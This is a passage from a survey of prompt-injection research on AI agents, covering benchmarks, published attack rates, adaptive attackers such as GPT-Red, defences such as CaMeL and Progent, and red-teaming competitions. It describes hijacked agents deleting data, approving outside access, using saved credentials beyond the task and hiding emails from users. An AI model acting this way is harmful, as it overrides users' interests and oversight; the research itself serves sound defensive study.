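*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write a post or report an issue but can't change the page's layout or anyone else's text. The agent's task is easy, such as adding a comment. The attacker wants something harmful, such as deleting the user's project or gaining access to it. Combining 21 attacker goals with two user tasks per site and two styles of injection gives 84 cases.

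In WASP, a language model reads the agent's log and decides whether the agent was diverted from the user's task. A program then checks the site's final state to determine whether the attacker achieved their goal. Depending on the model and harness, agents began to follow the injection in 17% to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures and completed 14 attacks.

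Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". Most of the attacker's goals take several steps, and the hijacked agents often clicked the wrong thing or returned to the user's task. The same agents completed only 2% to 21% of a set of ordinary tasks on these sites. Today's agents are far more capable, so the share that began to follow the injection is probably now the more useful figure.

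*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) found that WASP does not test defences rigorously enough, because an agent can complete the commenting task without reading the description that contains the injection. An agent or a defence can therefore score well by ignoring text that a real task would require it to read. The paper replaces this task with one in which the correct comment depends on the description's content.

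In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) automated the attacker with a program that watches the agent do the user's task, picks places the agent visits where an ordinary user could post text, and revises its attack text after failures. The test sites were a code host, a forum, a marketplace and a database manager. A language model judged the attack in each run as ignored, partial or complete, with a direct check of the site where one was available. A person verified every complete attack.

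They report 44 attacks, which is the number of successful runs, including repeats with the same goal. Their tables cover 100 runs in all:

| Model and harness | Sites | Runs | Began | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Browser Use | All four | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1, Browser Use | Forum | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, Browser Use | Forum | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, Agent-E | Code host | 15 | 9 | 7 |

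GPT-4o completed at most 4% of attacks in WASP and 33% in this test. Some of the increase must come from the adaptive attacker, which could try several versions of an attack within one run, but the harness and the tasks also changed. GPT-4o often began an attack and then stopped, particularly before deleting something, while GPT-4.1 finished every attack it began. In Agent-E, one component plans and another operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the other component has started following an attacker's instructions.

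These models were already old when the study came out, so the results are better evidence of how attacks unfold than of the risk from current products.

### Attacks collected from real websites

Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ (October 2026) come from live websites. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, took pages that its deployed agent had read over the previous year, kept the hostile text and rewrote the rest to protect privacy. The result is 38,675 pairs of pages, each with one hostile page and an otherwise identical clean one.

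The researchers ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks. They first used each injection as found, and if it failed, a program revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total. A check fixed in advance looked at the agent's answer, the state of the simulated accounts, or both. Some goals only required a changed answer, while others required an action such as altering the user's data:

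| Model | As found | Within 64 attempts | Answer goals | Action goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

All the rates are per task. The first column suggests that the attacks now on the web rarely work on these models, and the second suggests that this would change if attackers tried harder. The overall rates somewhat overstate the danger to users' accounts, because about 70% of the tasks had answer goals. A wrong answer can still be costly, for example if the employee is choosing a supplier.

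Using screenshots doesn't seem to make agents safer. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) reports average compromise rates above 90% on both of its agent interfaces, and pages that compromised one agent also compromised others.

A model that recognises an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as hostile when asked separately. A separate screening step might therefore help, but false alarms are a problem. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. A small detector trained on BrowseSafe++ wrongly flagged 1% to 7%, depending on the page format. Both results may be too favourable, because a page entered the collection only if a panel of language models had recognised the attack.

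### The rates that developers publish

Anthropic has published the most figures. When it launched a pilot of its Chrome extension in August 2025, it tested 123 cases from 29 scenarios, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called the latter rate "a catastrophic failure rate". In November 2025 Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk". SuperAlign relays Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent, which clicks and types in a graphical interface. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the 2026 results for newer models.

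| Model and setting | Attempts or test size | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome pilot, 2025 | 123 cases | Off | 23.6% |
| Chrome pilot, 2025 | 123 cases | On | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 attempts per environment | New training, plus added safeguards | About 1% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
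| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, Cowork harness | The test developed for the pilot | Probes and classifiers off | 0% |

The tests in the table differ, so the figures don't show a steady decline from 23.6% to zero. WorkOS reports the budget of 100 attempts for Opus 4.5, while Anthropic defines the rate as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. If 1% is the chance per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). If it is the chance per environment, the attacker would succeed in one environment in a hundred. For Opus 4.6, the rate more than quadrupled when the number of attempts rose from one to 200, so the distinction matters.

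The zeros in the last row come from a test that was about a year old, so developers had time to train against it. Models that scored zero can still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, most clearly Sonnet 5. No attack succeeded against it on the pilot's test, but BrowseSafe++'s adaptive attacker beat it in 30.7% of tasks. The two tests used different harnesses, and the 30.7% includes attacks that changed the agent's answer, but attacks with action goals still had a success rate of 7.9%.

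Opus 5's system card also reports no breaches in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent, the formula applied to AgentDojo earlier puts the upper bound on the breach rate at about 2.3%, and this bound covers only attacks like those in the set.

Other developers have published fewer comparable results. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives scores on injection benchmarks but doesn't separate browsers from other settings or report the effect of repeated attempts. Google's model card for Gemini 3 describes improvements over earlier models but gives no absolute rates. The three companies' browser agents can't be ranked from these documents.

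### Testing limits in the browser

Browser makers can also restrict what a hijacked agent can do, but those restrictions also limit what the agent can do for users. Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, was also the most limited, according to the University of Washington.

**Site permissions.** Users of Claude's extension can grant or revoke its access to each site. Google gives Chrome's agent "origin sets", which are meant to confine it to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether hostile text could influence that decision.

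*ceLLMate* (2025), a system that enforces policies on what an agent may do at each site, was tested with a good method. Its developers wrote 12 scripts that carry out WASP's 12 GitLab attacks directly, without a model, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. The policies blocked all 12, and better attack text wouldn't change that result. However, the user's tasks were only to comment on an issue and to upvote it, which need very few permissions. An agent that compares prices across the web needs access to sites that nobody can list in advance, so a strict policy would stop it or keep interrupting the user.

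Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin rule to agents. Wang and colleagues built a version of this rule for BrowserOS. It labels data with the origin it came from and asks the user before the agent writes that data to a different one. Violations fell to zero, and the agent took 2% to 6% longer, with no statistically significant loss of completed tasks. The main drawback is probably that it interrupts the user. An employee who often has the agent copy figures from webmail into an online spreadsheet would have to answer a question for each transfer.

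A request for the user's approval has to appear somewhere the agent can't click. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested agents that read a page with a planted note while signed in to a simulated service. In one scenario, the user only wanted a summary, but the agent also approved an outside application's access to the user's account. In the other, the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs, with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. It is less clear that the action in the second scenario was unauthorised, because the user had told the agent to complete whatever setup tasks the page listed.

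When Haiku was told that only the user could authorise access, 7 of 10 approval attacks still succeeded. Hossen then had the service check each request against a list of what the user's task had named. The list was fixed before the agent started. The agents still sent the request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one, and it accepted all 73 legitimate requests. This defence needs some way to supply the list to the service. It also needs the user to name the exact application or address, so the agent can no longer handle a vague request to finish the setup.

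**Logged-out browsing.** An agent in a separate, signed-out browser can't use the employee's accounts, so an attacker can't achieve most action goals. The attacker can still make it return a false answer, the goal type that succeeded most often in BrowseSafe++. Testers should also check for stored passwords. Syros and colleagues kept the sessions on their test sites separate, yet in three runs the agent used saved credentials to log in to a second site unrelated to the task, and deleted a database table or the user's account there. How much usefulness the agent loses by being signed out depends on the job. It can research hotels as well as before, but it can't open the inbox to find the sales figures.

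## Attackers that adapt to the defence

In the BrowseSafe++ tests, injections copied from live websites rarely worked until a program revised them. A developer who tested only the original injections would have greatly overestimated the agents' security.

Fixed lists of attacks often mislead in this way, partly because developers can train against them. Even a list the developers have never seen was usually written before the defence, so its attacks weren't designed to get past it, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else.

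Lists of test cases also go out of date. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against a recent model on a selection of existing test cases, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, although these attacks were not adaptive. The sample was small (the published attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases).

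The result of an adaptive test is hard to interpret unless the testers state how many attempts or how much computing time the attacker had, because success rates usually rise with more attempts. They also need to state what the attacker knows about the defence and what feedback the attacker gets from each attempt. An attacker who sees a filter's confidence score, rather than only the agent's final reply, can tell whether a new wording came closer to passing.

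### Twelve defences retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose own products face these attacks.

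Their automated attacks all run in a loop. A program proposes some texts, scores them against the defended model, keeps the promising ones and uses them to produce the next batch. For each defence, the researchers chose the version of this loop that they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to rule out scoring errors. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

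| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors screen for hostile text | Above 90% |
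| PIGuard | A separate detector screens for hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a neutral task and flags tool calls that appear both times | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Testers should state what the attacker knows, because it can change the result. The MELON defence, for example, works best if the attacker is unaware of its second run. The search broke MELON in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, and in 95% when the researchers supplied the published paper and code. Once a defence is published, its developers can't rely on attackers not knowing how it works.

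Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates can't be compared between defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. Two of the twelve mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules, so they have little to do with tool boundaries. More importantly, all twelve rely on a model, either the agent's own or a detector, behaving as hoped. The study is strong evidence against trusting such defences on the basis of fixed tests, but it doesn't cover systems that restrict the agent's actions from outside.

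On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded against all of them. A defence that withstands automated search may therefore still fail against human attackers.

### Repeated attempts

The US government had found the same problem in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. In the office workplace environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks, and tested them on tasks they had set aside, where the success rate was 81%.

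The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the victim's environment. The model tested is long out of date, but the rise in attack success from 11% to 81% was an early sign that testing with a fixed list of attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability.

CAISI also tried each of five attacks 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

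There is a simple formula for the effect of repetition. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An office assistant that obeys 2% of hostile emails has about a 64% chance of obeying at least one in a batch of 50, if the outcomes are independent.

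But attempts are often not independent. With *p* at 57% and *k* at 25, the formula predicts almost certain success, whereas CAISI measured 80%, probably because 57% is an average over five attacker goals of very different difficulty. In a hypothetical case where attacks succeeded 71% of the time on four goals and never on the fifth, the average would be 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. CAISI did find large differences between the goals. When scenarios differ like this, using the average in the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeating one attack.

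An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. In BrowseSafe++, 0.5% of the original injections worked on GPT-5.5. From that rate, the formula gives a 27% success rate over 64 attempts, but the measured rate was 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the formula gives 74%, but the measured rate was only 31%. The defender may learn too, since if the company notices one hostile email and blocks the sender, the next 49 never arrive.

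Testers should therefore measure the success rate at several budgets and not calculate it from a single attempt.

### Programs that learn to attack

Writing new attacks by hand for every model is slow, so developers have begun to train models to do it. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning (training by reward) behind OpenAI's recent production models. GPT-Red learned by playing against defending models:

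1. The training program picks a task for the defender, a goal for the attacker, and one place where outside text could enter, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red tries texts on the defender, sees what the defender does, and revises them.
3. It submits one final text. Automatic checks reject any text that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
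5. The training program updates both models and starts again.

In an experiment on step 2, an attacking model that saw the results of its earlier queries succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries on independent attempts. In early runs against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks, but training it against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness.

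OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the finished attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human entrants. Part of this gap comes from practice on the target. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no special training, roughly matched the humans without access to the defender and did much better with access. They caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may find kinds of attack that it misses.

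GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three attack goals against the live system, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

Few testers can afford a training run of that size. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper system, PIMiner, which doesn't train a model. It keeps a written library of what worked and failed in earlier attacks, selects the relevant entries for each new scenario, and revises its attack over about ten attempts. The library also works against models that weren't used to build it. In scenarios from the IPI Arena benchmark, PIMiner's attacks succeeded 61.9% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 42.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

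The rate for Claude represents nine successes in only 21 of those scenarios, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 24% to 63%, and includes the result for GPT-5.1. The test is good evidence that ten attempts can be enough, but it can't establish which model is safer.

#### Counting techniques as well as successes

An attacker can reach a high success rate by using one trick everywhere, but Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AUTOPI* that doing so leaves much of a defence untested. Their system, AutoPI, works through a published catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes. A language model writes an attack of each kind for every scenario, then revises the failed attacks using a judge's comments.

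Their argument has a short mathematical form. Let *C* be the set of all classes of attack, and let *R_c* be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best attacks from class *c*. A test that uses only some of the classes, *S*, can find the lowest survival rate in *S* but not necessarily the lowest overall:

min_{*c* ∈ *S*} *R_c* ≥ min_{*c* ∈ *C*} *R_c*

Leaving out a class can therefore only make an agent look safer than it is. Even the lowest rate on the right may overstate the agent's safety, because different classes may succeed in different scenarios and a real attacker can use them all.

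The way an attacker searches can greatly affect the results of a test. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single family of techniques. The general attacker could have used that family too, but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly. They also cite a system called ASPIRE, where a search that kept exploiting known weaknesses had a higher success rate than one that kept exploring (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

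On AgentDojo, AutoPI found a working attack on Qwen3.6-35B for more than 90% of the techniques, while no rival system exceeded 65%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, its success rate was 20% to 50% higher, in relative terms, than those of three recent rivals, and it broke the model with 25% to 400% more classes. There are six classes in all, so AutoPI presumably succeeded with five and the rivals with between one and four.

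Coverage is a useful second measure, but AutoPI has an advantage on it because the same catalogue guides its search and defines its score. Coverage also gives a technique that works once as much weight as one that works every time. The success rate is still better for estimating how often an agent fails, but coverage is more helpful to a developer who wants varied attacks for training. Damianakis and Psounis cite one experiment in which training on attacks that clustered around two templates made a model slightly more vulnerable to an unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

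### Training and filters

The main use of GPT-Red's attacks is to train other models. OpenAI included them in the training of GPT-5.6, and the results depend heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% of attempts |
| Human-written indirect injections from the 2025 competition, replayed | None |
| GPT-Red's new indirect injections in the same scenarios | Below 4% of attempts |
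| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and types of task kept out of training | About 11% to 50% |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's announcement and is for the version called GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers text typed by the user, so it is weak evidence about the boundary between tools and the model. The zero comes from a fixed list. The last row is probably the best guide to unfamiliar attacks, although OpenAI deliberately chose difficult material for it and scoring errors may make a perfect result impossible. GPT-5.6 was more robust than its predecessors on every test, but its training does not guarantee that it will resist the next attack.

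A filter works separately from the agent's model, but it also relies on a model's judgement. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes its filter as a trust boundary that expands during the task. A small fine-tuned language model divides each tool result into pieces and labels each as related or unrelated to the user's task, and the agent receives only the related pieces. Nothing outside the filtering model enforces the boundary, so ATrust filters for relevance rather than setting a fixed limit on actions.

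On AgentDyn, a benchmark where every task requires the agent to follow some outside instructions, ATrust cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 50.2% to 3.6%. The agent also remained useful, completing 43.3% of tasks with ATrust when it was not under attack, compared with 45.0% with no defence.

Zhang and Lu then tried two attacks designed against the defence. The success rate rose to 8.3% with the automated attack and 12.1% with the handwritten one. Both are far below 50.2%, as they emphasise, but the handwritten attack was a single fixed addition to every case. The results for MetaSecAlign suggest that a longer search could succeed much more often, so 12.1% is better treated as a minimum. Relevance is also a poor test for lies, because a false sales figure in an email about sales is still related to the task.

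Filters can cause harm even when they stop the attack. In one of Zhang and Lu's examples, a user with $1,810 asks a banking agent to transfer everything except the money for an electricity bill. The PIGuard filter detects an injection on the billing page and removes the whole page, including the amount due. The agent guesses that the bill is $100 and sends $1,710, leaving too little for the actual bill of $156.90. This still counts as a successful defence when measured by attack success rate.

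### Limits enforced outside the model

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tries to make the attacker's wording irrelevant. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design, which separates control (which actions to take) from data (the values those actions use). For the office assistant's sales chart, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts the figures, plots them and sends the chart to the colleague.
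2. A "quarantined" model, which can't call tools, reads the emails and returns the figures in a set format.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a written policy checks those labels and allows or blocks the call.

An email with an instruction to forward the inbox reaches only the quarantined model. The email can change the figures that model returns, but it can't add a step to the program. If the colleague's address also comes from an email, an attacker might change it, and the policy in step 4 has to catch the change.

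The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works, the policies are right, and the user's request and the tools classed as trusted are trustworthy. It doesn't ensure that the data is accurate, so the employee could still send a colleague a chart of false figures even if every step ran as planned.

#### Testing CaMeL and measuring its cost

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. Zhang and Lu found no successful attacks with three models and success rates of 0.2% and 0.5% with two others. *The Devil is in the Context* reports a rate of 2.5%, which probably represents one case. These scores are encouraging, but a benchmark mainly tests whether ordinary attacks succeed on ordinary tasks. A better test of the guarantee would let the attacker choose what the quarantined model returns and then check what the interpreter allows. The developers of ceLLMate did something similar for browsers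 by replacing the hijacked agent with a script.

Another approach is to check the program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert it into a model with a limited number of states and use a model checker to look for any path that breaks a rule, such as the rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. This method can also handle rules about a whole task, such as closing every ticket the agent opens, which CaMeL's call-by-call policies can't naturally express. It simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even the restricted version of Python CaMeL uses for its plans has features that make such analysis difficult.

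Estimates of the cost differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the cost comparatively modest. Zhang and Lu found a much higher cost on AgentDojo, with no attack present:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% | 32.2% |
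| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 33.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.0% | 52.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 90.1% | 43.5% |

Zhang and Lu were promoting a rival defence, and the earlier published figure for CaMeL with GPT-4o was 54%, so their set-up may have been unfavourable to CaMeL. They also give the four workplaces equal weight, which lowers CaMeL's average because it completed no more than 20% of the travel tasks with any model. On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the five models, much as Li and colleagues had found.

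*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of utility will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The results in the table are mixed. Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, lost the least utility, but Kimi-K2.5, which was the most capable without a defence, lost about half. Better planning also can't help with a task whose next step depends on an instruction that the privileged model never sees.

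#### Progent's permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes but checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Each rule names a tool and the inputs allowed for it. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send email to only one colleague. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text.

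The agent may later need more permissions, or fewer. The language model can propose a new policy, and a solver (a program that settles logical formulas exactly) compares it with the old one. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

so that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. Anything broader needs approval. A hostile email may fool the model into asking for more access, but it can't get that access without approval.

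On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that it maintained utility. However, this result hardly tests the guarantee, because they simulated a careless user by approving every request for broader permissions. The first policy alone, without any updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%, so the benchmark shows that a language model can write sensible policies for these tasks. The guarantee depends on the logic of the comparison, which testers could check by proposing broader policies directly and seeing whether any take effect.

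*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's protection relies on correct and complete policies. If the initial policy lets the assistant send mail to anyone, a guarantee that permissions won't grow helps little.

Approval is the other weak point. The solver can determine that permissions would grow, but not whether the user would want them to. If the employee says to do whatever Maria's email asks, a legitimate request from Maria and a planted one would both arrive as text in the inbox and lead to the same approval question. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, a manageable number.

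The loss of utility may be greater in other settings. *INFUSE* (2026) found that Progent reduced the task completion rate by 64% to 75%, in relative terms, on three of four models. The researchers had adapted Progent to command-line agents, so the result may not apply to the original version.

Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as a hostile product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They also exclude attacks that only change the agent's text. Exclusions like these leave out many attacks, since most of those in BrowseSafe++ aimed only to change the agent's answer.

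### Are unlimited attackers realistic?

Few real attackers know the user's exact request, have a description of the defence, and learn the result of every attempt. Damianakis and Psounis, whose test assumes all three, call its assumptions deliberately permissive. They note that every failed attempt is a chance to get caught, and say that their numbers don't estimate the risk in ordinary use. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *CART* that their adaptive testing system produces more failures than a typical user would meet, because it concentrates on weaknesses as it finds them.

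Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because otherwise a test may measure the attacker's limitations. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure only because breaking it would take an impossible amount of computation, as in cryptography, but they don't think a defence qualifies if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day.

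The reply is convincing against a developer's claim that a defence stops prompt injection. It is less convincing as a forecast of what an office will face next month, because a filter that takes a day of computing to beat may well deter someone who sends the same email to thousands of companies. Nasr and colleagues also say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The risk of getting caught deters attackers less than it might seem to, because they can practise elsewhere. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the vending machine, PIMiner reuses its library across models, and CAISI's attacks worked in workplaces they weren't written for. An attacker with a copy of the same commercial assistant could make hundreds of attempts in private and send the victim only the one that worked. The copy would have to resemble the victim's system, so private tools and unusual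 permissions may offer some protection, but anyone can practise on a widely sold product with standard settings.

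## Public competitions and developers' own tests

Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts, but people still find openings that automated attackers miss, as human competitors did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. A public competition recruits hundreds or thousands of people, pays those who succeed and records every attempt. Developers also test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

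### How a competition works

The organisers write a set of scenarios, each with an agent, its tools and a harmful action that attackers try to make the agent take. If the attacker is a third party, they also specify where the hostile text goes, such as the body of an email. Entrants type an attack into a web page, see how the agent responds and try again. In both of the large competitions described below, the organisers hid the models' names so that entrants couldn't pick a target by reputation.

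People cannot judge thousands of attempts a day, so programs and language models evaluate them first. An entrant who disagrees with the result can sometimes appeal to a human judge.

Prize rules affect which attacks the organisers collect. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so an entrant could take the prize from another by writing a shorter one. This encouraged people to keep working on challenges that someone had already beaten, but it favoured brief attacks over reliable ones. An entrant's attack also counted as successful only if the agent completed the user's task as well as the attacker's, whereas an attack from the automated search only had to achieve the attacker's goal.

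Organisers have to decide who sees the successful attacks, because these would help both developers and criminals. After the indirect-injection competition described below, each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, Qwen3 VL. None of these 95 attacks worked on any closed model.

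### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran a competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the competition. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

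In one of the 44 scenarios, the agent is a medical clerk that may look up only the current patient's record, and the attacker, who is the user, wants someone else's. In others, the attacker plants text in outside data, such as a log entry meant to make the agent change file permissions across a system. The planted attacks worked far more often:

| Type of violation | User's own message | Planted in outside data |
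|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are per user session. The overall session rate was 12.7%, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is a rate of 3.4% per attempt. The two figures would be consistent if a typical session contained three or four attempts.

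Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario. Claude models had the lowest attack success rates. The rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high, because the organisers added it late, when entrants had already had time to practise.

#### The benchmark built from the attacks

The organisers turned the best attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge, then kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This produced 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840 for 22 models and 44 scenarios. Entrants had therefore beaten almost every model several times in almost every scenario.

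Zou and colleagues ran the benchmark on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks, the rate approached 100% for most models. High rates are expected, since every attack in the benchmark had already worked on at least one model. The attacks' success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition, is more informative.

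Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A company that runs two agents on related models therefore can't rely on one to resist an attack that works on the other.

More capable models resisted attacks somewhat better on average, but with so many exceptions that size and capability were poor guides to robustness. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not proportionally harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but quite different attack success rates. Extra reasoning time improved robustness slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hardly at all for o3-mini.

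### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

Gray Swan's next large competition covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models. 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used ordinary tools, 15 involved coding and 8 required the agent to operate a graphical interface.

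In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A marketing email contains text meant to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees a summary that looks normal and misses the deadline.

In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the verdict rule had two conditions. The agent had to take the harmful action, which a program checked, and conceal it in its final reply, which a language model scored. The other seven scenarios used only the program.

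Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% on agents using a graphical interface and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

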